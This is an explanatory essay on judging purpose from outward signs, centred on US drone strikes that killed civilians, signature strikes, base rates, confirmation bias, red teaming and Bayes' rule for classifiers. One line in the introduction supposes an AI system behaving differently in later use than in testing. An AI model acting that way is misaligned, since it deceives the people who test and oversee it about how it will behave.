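# How to Know Whether a Drone or Another Technological Artifact Is Benign or Malign

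## The question and the terms it needs

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself a weapon. A large one has a remote crew, often on another continent, that watches the ground through its cameras. Suppose such a drone is circling over a city at war, and a car has stopped at a crossing. The crew has to decide whether the car carries a bomb. The people at the crossing can hear the drone's engine and have to decide whether it is only watching or is about to fire. Neither side can ask the other, so both have to judge purpose from outward signs such as shape, sound and movement.

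In early 2017, an American warplane hit a dark-coloured car at an intersection in West Mosul, Iraq, because US forces took it for a car bomb. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, reported that the car held no bomb. Majid Mahmoud Ahmed was driving his wife and two children away from the battle. The strike killed all four of them and three other civilians. In *Living Under Drones*, a report that Malik (2012) reposted, researchers at Stanford and New York University wrote that drones hovered day and night over communities in northwest Pakistan, where people worried that a strike might come at any moment. Afghans who had witnessed airstrikes learned to recognise the buzzing of drones and dread it, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

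How can an observer infer the purpose from the signs, and how sure can they be? The question applies to a person or vehicle seen from the air, an unmarked drone overhead, a device that may hide a function, and an AI system that may behave differently in later use than in a test.

### How a drone strike works

The United States has relied mostly on two armed drones, the Predator (now retired) and the larger Reaper. According to *Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023), a Predator could fly 24-hour missions at up to 25,000 feet. It carried two Hellfire missiles and targeted them with an infrared sensor, high-definition video cameras and a laser that marks the target. A Reaper carries up to eight of the missiles. Enemark uses "armed drone" only for reusable aircraft, which excludes drones that crash into their targets. Including them is more useful for this question, because a person in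 the street has to judge both kinds in the same way.

A pilot flies the drone, a sensor operator works the cameras and the laser, and a mission coordinator gives them intelligence. Image analysts elsewhere watch the same live video. The U.S. Air Force claims these analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun when the picture is zoomed in. Watching takes more people than flying. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots and a video crew of 30 for one 24-hour patrol.

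The route to a decision depends on how the target came up. Thompson, in *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article from the years when the Predator still flew, distinguishes deliberate strikes, for which staff nominate and vet the target beforehand, from dynamic ones, in which the target turns up while the aircraft is overhead. Most strikes by the unit in the article were dynamic. They run roughly as follows:

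1. The crew finds what it believes is a valid target and tells a joint terminal attack controller, the specialist with the ground force who directs air attacks.
2. The ground force commander has a targeting specialist estimate the likely harm to bystanders, and has a military lawyer check the strike against the law of armed conflict.
3. The commander asks the first one-star general in the chain of command for approval.
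4. The controller passes the crew a standard briefing and clears it to attack.
5. The pilot releases the missile, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target to guide it in. If the situation changes during the flight, the operator can slide the laser over to empty ground and the missile will go there instead.

All this can take a few minutes or several hours. Afterwards the crew, its commanders and the analysts keep watching the video to judge what the weapon did. The military calls this battle damage assessment. According to The Conversation, it can include seeing people collect the dead for burial.

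Thompson describes how the procedure is meant to run. Khan shows one such strike in a chat log from East Mosul, dated January 13, 2017. A ground controller and a drone crew noted a man on a rooftop with a rifle beside him, entered a count of the men, women and children they had seen at a building, entered its coordinates, cleared the attack and fired. Near the end of the log, after further strikes, somebody typed that there seemed to be children as well. Three families had been inside, and eight civilians died. The log shows the steps in their proper order, but they relied on a mistaken belief about who was in the building, which no later approval could correct.

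### Four judgements

That belief combines several judgements. *Detection* is judging that something is there. *Classification* is judging what kind of thing it is. *Identification* is judging which individual it is or which party it belongs to. *Assessment of intent* is judging what it is meant to do.

US forces detected the car in West Mosul and correctly recognized it as a car, but that didn't establish whose it was. They presumably mistook a family's car for one belonging to the Islamic State, the jihadist group they were fighting, and they were certainly wrong about what it was doing at the intersection. The term "car bomb" obscures the step from recognizing an object to judging its purpose. It names a kind of object, so applying it looks like classification, which works well with camera images. But overhead images don't show explosives inside a closed car, so an observer who calls the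 car a bomb has usually guessed the driver's purpose first and inferred the contents from that guess.

Identification failed in Mosul, but observers can disagree about intent even when it succeeds. US officials did so over the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, who was killed on January 3, 2020, when two missiles from a Reaper hit his vehicle near Baghdad's airport. The Americans knew who he was and had secret details of his visit. Yet Enemark recounts that the US defence secretary acknowledged he had seen no specific evidence of a threat to American embassies just before the strike, while the secretary of state insisted that Soleimani posed an imminent threat.

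Mistakes can also happen much earlier. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces struck a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State fighting position. Khan reports that a military review later found that the object was a child. This was a mistake of classification, of a kind that a reader of the Air Force's remark about women, children and guns would think unlikely.

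The standard case for drones is that their crews have time to get such things right. A Reaper can stay over a target for hours, and an officer quoted by Thompson says this lets the crew characterise the target in depth and so make sure it is hostile. Long watching surely helps with some of this. But Khan found strikes that went ahead on only seconds of footage, and video from the air often doesn't show people inside buildings, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade cars and market stalls, however long the crew watches.

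### Labels and errors

The observer can give an object one of four labels. A *friend* belongs to the observer's own side, an *enemy* belongs to the side it is fighting, and a *neutral* belongs to neither. *Unknown* describes the observer's knowledge rather than the object, since every unknown object is in fact a friend, an enemy or a neutral. An object shown not to be a friend could therefore still be neutral, and one that merely hasn't been shown to be a friend could be any of the three. For example, an aircraft that doesn't answer a coded radio challenge may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken radio.

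Observers under pressure tend to drop the two middle labels. On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of a second aircraft and a special operations unit on the ground tracked a convoy in central Afghanistan for more than four hours. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that they were trying to decide whether it was friend or foe. The vehicles were carrying civilians, who were neither, and an airstrike hit them. Similarly, in December 2024, people in the United States from Massachusetts to California reported unidentified drones, and The Intercept (2024) quoted a demand to shoot them down at a time when no one knew whose they were.

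The choice of label can determine whether someone is killed, because the law of war's principle of distinction allows an attacker to target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. The observer's sympathies do not change who or what may be targeted.

An observer can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless thing classed as hostile, and a *false negative* is a hostile thing classed as harmless. How much harm each does depends on who is judging. If the crew above the crossing makes a false positive, it kills a family, while a false negative may let a bomb through. For the people below, a false positive means a few minutes in a shelter, and a false negative may mean death. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city within range of small Russian drones, the authorities count about 200 civilians killed and 2,000 wounded by drones in a year, and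 The Irish Times' *‘Human safari’* (2026) describes a mother who checks a chat group for warnings before she walks her daughter home from day care. It makes sense for her to treat any buzzing as an attack. It makes less sense where drones hover around the clock, as they did in northwest Pakistan, because nobody can take cover all day. A crew that treated every possible threat as hostile would massacre civilians.

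How much a suspicious sign should count depends on the *base rate*, the share of hostile cases in the population before considering any evidence about the individual. If one car in ten thousand at the crossing carries a bomb, the base rate is one in ten thousand, however oddly a particular car behaves. The same odd behaviour is weaker grounds for alarm there than on a street where one car in ten carries a bomb.

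Counting errors requires *ground truth*, meaning the facts used to check a classification, or labels that stand in for those facts. In an air war, often only labels are available. Khan obtained 1,311 of the US military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, covering strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The assessors rated 216 reports "credible", meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. They interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. They regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. After the August 2021 strike in Kabul, which killed ten members of one family, officials at first cited a secondary explosion to support their account (Air Force Times, 2021).

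Each wrongly dismissed report leaves a false positive recorded as a correct strike, so an error rate calculated from the military's labels would very likely be too low. Khan's files are good evidence of how observers go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate the true rate either, because they cover only strikes that somebody had already flagged, out of more than 50,000 that American forces carried out in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years.

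### Distance, and why purpose is hard to see

The difficulty may come from distance, in which case a closer look would remove it. Coeckelbergh (2013) develops a version of this idea in *Drones, information technology, and distance*. He starts from Aristotle's two conditions for holding someone responsible for an act: nobody forced it, and the person knew what he was doing. Coeckelbergh argues that someone who fights through a screen does not fully meet the second condition. Something like a dot replaces the opponent's face and body, and without the face, the fighter loses the inhibition that makes killing hard at close range. The screen therefore creates epistemic distance (the fighter does not fully know what his act does to people on the ground) as well as moral distance. Drawing on Heidegger, Coeckelbergh also makes the stronger claim that the operator sees the person as a target from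 the start, rather than first seeing a person neutrally and then failing to sympathise. If he is right, the operator applies the label before considering the evidence, and the label affects how he interprets it.

Coeckelbergh then takes back part of this. Surveillance cameras can now show faces, and crews may watch the same people for days or even months. The crews see these people with their children and, after a strike, see the mourning. He calls the result "empathic bridging" and thinks it makes killing harder. He grants that it does not in general stop operators from killing, and that he is relying on press interviews with them. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews stationed in the Sahel, goes further and calls it a myth that drone operators are always distant from their targets.

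For the crew over the crossing, though, sympathizing with a man is different from knowing his purpose. A crew that has watched him play with his children knows him better as a human being, but it may be no closer to knowing whether he is a militant, since militants have children too.

The same gap exists when we judge the drone itself. As a working definition, a *malign* thing is one disposed to cause serious wrongful harm, and a *benign* thing is one that isn't. The disposition may lie in a thing's design, in how somebody uses it or, if it runs on a program trained on data, in behaviour it has learned. Most drones are benign in use. Enemark mentions drones that deliver medical supplies, monitor endangered wildlife and rescue pets, and adds that even people who need a drone's help may fear it, because they associate drones with violence. They have some reason to, since in 2016 the Islamic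 State modified small drones that anyone could buy so that they could drop grenades.

An observer can see an artifact's form, but its purpose concerns what will happen next and lies partly in the mind of an operator who may be miles away and have every reason to hide it. An observer can learn little even from a drone that isn't moving. In Castanet's *How Russian drones targeting civilians are turning one Ukrainian city into a 'human safari'*, a woman who lives outside Kherson says that attack drones often land on rooftops when their batteries run low and take off again when a person or a car appears. Some people in the city carry detectors that pick up a drone's video signal and show them exactly what the Russian pilot sees. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Russia's everyday manhunt of Ukrainians in Kherson* describes the moment when the static clears and the streets appear from above. Even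 then, it remains unclear whom the pilot is following.

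## Inferring an enemy from behaviour

The United States has chosen the targets of its drone strikes in two ways. Sometimes officials decide that a particular, named person may be killed, and a crew then has to find him and confirm his identity. In a *signature strike*, nobody knows who the targets are. Officials approve the attack because the targets' behaviour matches a pattern, the signature, that they take to mark militants. The crew infers intent from what it can see, without identifying anyone.

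Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* dates the practice to early 2008, when the Bush administration stopped requiring American operators in Pakistan to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. That summer it loosened the rule again, to what one official called a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." By one account, Barack Obama objected when a CIA official told him the agency didn't necessarily know who the targets were, but he let the strikes in Pakistan continue and authorised them in Yemen in April 2012. ProPublica reported that strikes on unidentified people might account for most of the drone attacks in the two countries.

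Zenko, a political scientist, also argues that the first American targeted killing was a signature strike. On November 3, 2002, a CIA Predator in Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that had bombed the warship USS *Cole*. An analyst had recognised his voice on a call from the car, so Zenko's label seems wrong for him. It fits the five other men better, because the CIA didn't know who they were. They died because they had got into al-Harithi's car, and one turned out to be an American citizen. The women travelling with the group had got into another car, and an official said afterwards that the CIA would not have fired if they had been in al-Harithi's.

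### The missing premise

The inference behind a signature strike runs as follows:

1. Militants do X.
2. This person does X.
3. So this person is probably a militant.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Militants drink tea, and a man drinking tea is no more likely to be a militant for it. The argument needs a further premise, which is that few people other than militants do X. One way to express this is a *likelihood ratio*: the share of militants who do X, divided by the share of other people who do. Suppose 60% of militants do X. If 2% of everyone else does too, the ratio is 30 and X is strong evidence. If 50% of everyone else does, the ratio is 1.2 and X is worth almost nothing. The first premise is equally true in both cases. (Even a ratio of 30 can leave a person probably innocent if militants are rare enough, which is where the base rate comes in.)

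Zenko quotes an extreme example from the memoirs of Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam as a young officer. When a helicopter crew spotted a peasant who looked remotely suspicious, the pilot would circle and fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took that as evidence of hostile intent and aimed the next burst at him. Enemy fighters do move when shot at, but so does nearly everyone else, so the movement was little evidence of hostile intent.

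The Obama administration never spoke publicly about which signatures it used. ProPublica collected the examples that officials, most of them anonymous, had given to reporters between 2008 and early 2013. In Pakistan they included:

- convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run
- training camps
- people assembling a car bomb
- travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound
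- keeping company with known militants
- large groups of armed men
- armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border

These signatures differ greatly in strength. Assembling a car bomb would be excellent evidence if a crew could really see it, because hardly anyone does so for an innocent reason. Going in and out of a compound is weaker evidence, since militants' relatives and presumably people selling them food do so too. A large group of armed men could be a militia, or a wedding party in a region where many men own rifles. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", and a senior official repeated a joke that the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks and thought it was a terrorist training camp. Neither remark should be taken as an actual rule, but people who had seen the programme from inside evidently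 thought some of its signatures were very weak.

Several of the descriptions also assume the conclusion they are meant to support, as the label "car bomb" did in Mosul. A camera can show men exercising or shooting at targets, but an analyst has to infer that they are training for terrorism. An official who lists "training camps" as a signature has therefore assumed, when it needs defending, that few other groups of men in the area would look like that from the air.

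Officials said the rules were stricter in Yemen, where a strike needed a clear indication that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that the targets were plotting against Americans. One official gave the example of a truck fitted out to attack the US embassy in Sanaa. Strikes were not supposed to target low-level fighters in Yemen's civil conflict, but ProPublica reported that experts thought some had hit such fighters.

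Officials defended the practice by saying that the intelligence was thorough and drew on days of drone surveillance and other sources, and that people who looked unimportant could be essential to an organisation. One told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2010 that the targets' "actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat". This argument is stronger than the list of signatures suggests, because analysts who watch a person or place for long enough can build a *pattern of life*, a record of its routine. A whole routine may be rare among innocent people even if each part of it is common. Many men carry rifles, and many drive towards the border at night, but far fewer do both every week and also visit a house where somebody makes bombs.

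But the defence works only if somebody has checked how often harmless people match the whole pattern, and officials offered no such figures. They avoided the subject on the record. When a questioner raised signature strikes in April 2012, John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, answered that he had been speaking about strikes on individuals. Anonymous officials told reporters that the criteria had tightened under Obama. The only change Zenko could confirm was the CIA's new name for the strikes, "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

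### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Far more is known about how the US military killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The military was looking for a particular car and struck Ahmadi's under its rules for self-defence, so this was not a signature strike in the CIA's sense. But nobody in the strike team knew who Ahmadi was, and they decided from the way he spent his day that he was an attacker.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US forces were finishing their evacuation. General Frank McKenzie, in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published, said that in the 36 hours before the strike his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Some of it conflicted. One detail kept recurring, which was that the attackers would use a white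 Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence linked ISIS-K planners to a compound in the city, and on the morning of August 29 the military had as many as six Reapers watching it. McKenzie gave this account of what they saw:

- **8:52 a.m.** A white Corolla arrived at the compound. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him.
- **9:05 a.m.** The car picked up another man, who was also carrying a bag.
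- **9:35 a.m.** It stopped at a second compound, and all three men went in.
- **11:19 a.m.** The men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot. At about this time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.
- **12:11 p.m.** The car stopped at an office building, where it stayed for over an hour.
- **2:00 p.m.** It returned to the second compound. Several men loaded the boot, and at 3:47 it left with four men aboard.
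- **4:11 to 4:39 p.m.** The driver dropped off his passengers at three different places.
- **4:51 p.m.** He backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day.
- **4:53 p.m.** A single Hellfire missile hit the car.

The courtyard was at Ahmadi's home. The missile killed three men and seven children. The second compound was the office of Nutrition and Education International, the American aid group that employed him as an engineer.

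*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which *The New York Times* obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages record how the analysts interpreted what they saw. The innocent explanations come from the newspaper's interviews in Kabul and from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Nobody counted how often harmless drivers in Kabul did the same things, so any estimate of the likelihood ratios has to be rough.

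| What the analysts saw | Hostile reading | Innocent reading | How much more likely if he was an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla | The car in the intelligence reports | The most common car in Afghanistan | Several times, but the same goes for every other white Corolla in Kabul |
| A stop at the watched compound | A visit to ISIS-K planners | A visit to his boss's home | Many times if it was the right compound, hardly at all if it wasn't |
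| A computer bag | A bomb, since the airport attacker had used such a bag | His boss's laptop | Slightly, because office workers carry such bags every day |
| Containers that men loaded carefully | Explosives | Water for a house with an unreliable supply | Slightly, because people are careful with anything heavy |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | Avoiding surveillance cameras | Driving colleagues to and from work | About equally likely |
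| Someone shutting the gate behind the car, and someone running in the courtyard | Accomplices at a staging site | A man arriving home to his family | About equally likely |

Only the first two observations could have justified much suspicion, and the first mattered mainly in combination with the second, so the case depended on whether the military was watching the right building. McKenzie insisted that it was, saying that militants had fired rockets at the airport from there the next day. But the *Times* found that Ahmadi had stopped at his boss's house, and the released pages put the rocket launch about 200 metres from the supposed compound. The *Times* also identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The intelligence may therefore have been nearly right about the car and the neighbourhood, but the military followed the wrong man and never tracked the Corolla it should have been looking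 for. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later told reporters that the intelligence itself had probably been correct and that the failure lay in tying it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The other four signs were each weak, but weak signs can add up. McKenzie explained that over the course of a day "you begin to build probabilities", and he attributed the decision to the cumulative force of the intelligence, the car's position and its nearness to the airport. If each of four independent signs is one and a half times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent person, together they are about five times as likely (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). Ahmadi's signs were not independent, though. A man who runs errands for an aid group will have bags, jugs, passengers and a winding route all on the same day, and once an analyst knows about the passengers, the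 winding route adds almost no information. Counting each sign separately therefore makes an ordinary day's work look like much stronger evidence of an attack than it is.

The analysts were also likely to overrate each sign because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that support what one already believes. After 8:52 they believed that they might be following a bomber, and they judged that a package contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size". Probably nobody would have concluded that about a package going into some other car. The analysts saw the package as a threat because they were already suspicious, then treated that interpretation as new support for their suspicion. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Zenko as saying that everybody was "primed to look for another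 car bomb" in the days before the strike, after the airport bombing and the president's warnings of another attack.

Some of what the analysts saw should have made them less suspicious. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, which an ISIS-K member carrying a bomb would have had good reason to avoid because the two groups were enemies. The driver unloaded jugs at an office in the morning, came back there for much of the afternoon, and then drove three people around the city and let them out one at a time. An attacker could have done all of this, but it was somewhat more likely behaviour for somebody at work. Khan doesn't describe the analysts becoming less suspicious at any point.

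Suspicion of Ahmadi spread to other people. When a man opened and shut the courtyard gate, an official took him for part of the plot, largely because he had closed it so quickly and because someone was running in the courtyard. The man was Ahmadi's cousin, who had once worked as a contractor for the US military. The Intercept reports that Ahmadi's children were rushing to the car to greet him when the missile struck, and from above, running children would look much like running accomplices. One person told investigators that, by this point, new intelligence indicated the airport attack would not happen until the following day. But the strike team worried that it would lose the car if it waited.

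Officials at first supported the strike by citing a secondary explosion, a fireball much larger than a Hellfire should produce. McKenzie later said a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. Just Security asks whether the military has treated burning gas tanks as proof of a successful strike in other cases too. If it has, its records list still more false positives as correct strikes.

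### From "righteous strike" to mistake

The next day, a Pentagon briefer said the strike had hit a vehicle "known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat", as Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021) records. On September 1, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called it "a righteous strike" and said an Islamic State facilitator was among the dead. On September 10, the *Times* published its evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water. A week later, McKenzie withdrew the claims, called the strike a tragic mistake and took responsibility for it.

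The pages that the *Times* published in January 2023 make the earlier statements look worse. Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes. Within three hours they had reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead, and an officer had told two of the top American commanders in Afghanistan. Later that day Central Command announced that it was assessing the possibility of civilian casualties but had "no indications at this time". According to *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021), Said attributed the false statements to officials' wish to release information quickly and found no sign that anyone had twisted it. His explanation may hold for the claim that the car had carried a bomb, but it is harder to accept for the statement about civilian casualties, unless its writer had not heard from the analysts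 who watched the video.

Said, who worked outside the chain of command that had carried out the strike, led the second official inquiry. His full report is classified, but according to the Air Force Inspector General's fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), his team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). Said concluded that everyone involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, and that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" had led to the deaths. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* quotes his verdict on the decision: "It was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect." He found no violation of law, including the law of war, and left any discipline to the commanders.

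Said's investigators later found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though nobody noticed at the time. Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that "you have to be looking for it". He meant this as an excuse, and it may excuse an individual operator, but it raises the question of why nobody on the strike team had the job of looking. The CIA, which was also following the car with a drone, saw children moments before impact, but its analysts were not with the strike team and the information didn't get through in time. The military's supporting analysts could add context only by typing into a secure chat.

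### Was Kabul a special case?

Said called the strike unique and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. American forces had just lost 13 people, had no one outside the airport to go and look, and thought another attack was hours away. According to Said, analysts spend days or longer establishing a pattern of life before an ordinary counterterrorism strike. McKenzie said there had been no time for that in Kabul, and he applied the lesson only to defensive strikes under time pressure. For such strikes, Said recommended reducing the risk of confirmation bias, sharing information better, and reviewing how crews check for civilians.

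Said has a point about time. A week of watching Ahmadi would probably have saved his life, because it would have shown that his erratic route was his usual drive to the office, very likely with the same jugs of water each time.

The Just Security article, whose author had worked on drone policy in government, replies that eight hours of surveillance is nothing like a soldier firing at a car that speeds towards a checkpoint. McKenzie had said that "this was not a rushed strike". The team used methods the military had developed over many years, and several of its mistakes had little to do with time pressure. Although American forces had been in Kabul for 20 years, the team apparently didn't know that one of the buildings was the office of an American aid group. Six years earlier, an American aircrew had failed to use a list of protected sites properly, mistaken a hospital for a Taliban building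 and killed more than 40 people. The one difference the article grants is that the rules for this strike reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and about civilians, while many other strikes require "near certainty". But a higher threshold doesn't help much if the analysts' estimate is wrong. A few more hours of surveillance would presumably have made the Kabul team more certain, because it was seeing what it expected to see.

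Later evidence gives the critics some support. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, describes a 2023 strike in Syria that killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and his sheep. The intended target was a senior al-Qaeda figure, and the strike was not carried out to defend an airport. A US official later admitted, "we are no longer confident we killed a senior AQ official".

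One or two known cases can't establish how often the method fails. The Kabul strike was unusual in that it happened in a city full of foreign reporters, who could talk to Ahmadi's colleagues and find security camera footage. Zenko estimates that the United States carried out 350 to 400 comparable strikes in Pakistan for which no documentary evidence is available. The lack of similar scandals from those strikes is therefore weak evidence that they hit the right people. Said may be right that most crews have more time than the one in Kabul had, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the extra time has made them accurate.

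### Arguing against the target

More time doesn't help if the people who see something inconvenient can't make the others listen. In February 2010, US forces attacked a convoy in Uruzgan province after hours of surveillance. Screeners in Florida had reported seeing children, but the Predator crew in Nevada didn't believe them. In the transcripts that Cloud, Moore and Welsh published, a crew member complains that the screeners are quick to call out children and slow to call out rifles. By the time the reports reached the ground force, the children were being described as adolescents. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, and Afghan elders counted 23 dead, including two small boys. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's investigation, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew, as well as command posts that failed to pass on what they knew. Unlike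 the crucial observation in Kabul, which reached the strike team too late, the screeners' warning arrived in time, but they had no power to stop the attack and the crew explained their objection away.

CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that Said proposed using a *red team* to play devil's advocate about the intelligence. The Pentagon had already defined such a team in its doctrine as an independent group that explores alternatives from the perspective of adversaries and others. In targeting, someone other than the people building the case would ask how each observation could be explained if the target were harmless. In Kabul, a red team could have asked how many white Corollas had passed the compound that week, or what else five men might carry carefully. The most useful question would have been who occupied the building where the car spent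 so much of the day, which someone with a list of aid groups could have answered.

A red team that watches the same video and knows no more about Kabul than the analysts do may not think of the innocent explanation. It also needs the authority to delay a strike, which the Florida screeners lacked. If its members object to every target, commanders will learn to ignore them.

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted red teaming as part of its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which drew on lessons from Kabul. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* assigned red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. The department was supposed to complete the plan's 133 actions by the end of September 2025, and for a while it made progress. The Army reopened a school for red teams and taught the first course in the autumn of 2023, and the command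 in charge of the most secretive special operations units developed its own training on cognitive bias. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the programme's staff sometimes acted as a red team themselves and pushed back on strikes.

Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". ProPublica reports that he polled the country's top commanders about cutting it and that none wanted to end it. Nine chose the least drastic of his three options, which would have kept the programme with 65% fewer staff, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's acting secretary disagreed and called the programme redundant. Hegseth then cut most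 of its staff and almost all of its funding.

The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found in May that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives. The department had partly completed the objective on misidentification and bias by February 2025, but the inspector general now rates it "at risk". The Army has stopped paying for red-team instructors. The Joint Staff, which advises the defence secretary, attributed this to funding constraints and said it was exploring alternative training with a university. The department also never set a common level of confidence that an officer must reach before declaring *positive identification*, the military's standard for being sure enough that a target is lawful. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had not asked for one. The evaluation covered whether the department had carried out the plan, so it doesn't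 show how well red teams prevent mistakes.

The programme still exists, but with far fewer staff. A federal law requires the Pentagon to run its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub for training and research. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported in July that the centre had nine staff, down from 40 in January 2025. Wes Bryant, who used to run its assessments of civilian harm, said that the department had kept "a thread of the program" mainly so that it could claim to be obeying the law. ProPublica counted around two dozen people doing this work across the whole military, some part-time, down from almost 200. Central Command had one left when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100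 children. Early reports on the military's investigation blamed outdated intelligence. Senators have asked whether the cuts contributed, but no public evidence has settled the question.

The centre's remaining staff have built a prototype AI assistant for analysing data about civilians in an area of operations. According to The Intercept, it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97% during an Army exercise. This might help a small staff keep up, but it does not replace an independent objection, and the 97% figure does not measure accuracy.

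In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, sent Hegseth a proposal to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff. Several officials told ProPublica that the commanders supported it, but as of August it was still only a proposal. It would let the regional commands rebuild their civilian-harm teams. But the tasks listed in Colby's memo all happen after a strike: investigating civilian harm, reporting it to Congress and paying those harmed. It's unclear whether anyone would again have the job of arguing against a target beforehand.

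## What a machine's label shows about one person

The analysts in Kabul followed one car for eight hours and judged each sign by intuition. An intelligence agency looking for militants among millions of people can't do that, so it may use a *classifier*, a program that weighs facts about a person to put that person in a category. A classifier applies the same weights to everyone, and last week's bombing doesn't change them. But someone still has to work out what its output means for a particular person, and it is easy to get this badly wrong.

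### From data to a label

Engineers usually build a classifier like this:

1. They choose *features*, which are measurements they can make on everyone, such as how many phone masts a handset connects to in a week.
2. They collect examples of people whose category they think they know, some militants and some not.
3. A training procedure searches for the combination of features that best separates the two sets of examples.
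4. The program applies that combination to new people and gives each one a score.
5. Somebody picks a cut-off, and the program flags everyone who scores above it.

One common method is the *random forest*. The training procedure builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, so the trees make different mistakes. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about some of the features ("more than 40 masts?", "mostly incoming calls?"). A person's score is the share of trees that label the person "militant".

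A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance that the person is a militant only if somebody has checked that about 80 in every 100 people with that score are militants. The data don't determine the cut-off for labelling someone a militant. Raising it spares more innocent people but misses more militants. An organisation that runs out of names can get more by lowering the cut-off, without learning anything new about anyone.

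### From a label to a probability

Suppose a tool catches 90% of militants and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other people, and it has just flagged a man. His life depends on the chance that a flagged person is innocent. The 0.1% is instead the chance that an innocent person gets flagged, so it doesn't show that he is 99.9% likely to be a militant.

Bayes' rule connects the two. Write M for "this person is a militant", F for "the tool flags this person", and P(M | F) for the probability of M given F. There are two ways to calculate the share of the population who are both militants and flagged. One is to take the share who are militants and multiply it by the fraction of militants the tool flags. The other is to take the share who are flagged and multiply it by the fraction of flagged people who are militants. Both must give the same answer:

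P(M) × P(F | M) = P(F) × P(M | F)

Dividing both sides by P(F) gives Bayes' rule:

P(M | F) = P(F | M) × P(M) / P(F)

The flags come partly from militants and partly from everyone else, so

P(F) = P(F | M) × P(M) + P(F | not M) × P(not M)

The chance that a flagged person is a militant is the number of militants flagged divided by the total number of people flagged.

In a city of one million people, 100 of whom are militants, the tool flags 90 of the militants. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 people, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,090 people flagged, about 1,000 are innocent, so a flagged person has about an 8% chance of being a militant.

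The flag is still very informative, because it raises the probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 12. That is enough to justify looking at the person more closely, but nowhere near enough to justify killing him.

### People already under suspicion

An intelligence officer could fairly reply that officers run such a tool only on people they already have some reason to suspect, and that militants are much more common in that group.

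The reply is correct as far as the arithmetic goes. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900. If one person in ten in the group is a militant, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9, and the flag raises them to 100 to 1. The tool's flags were right 8% of the time in the city, but in this group they are right about 99% of the time.

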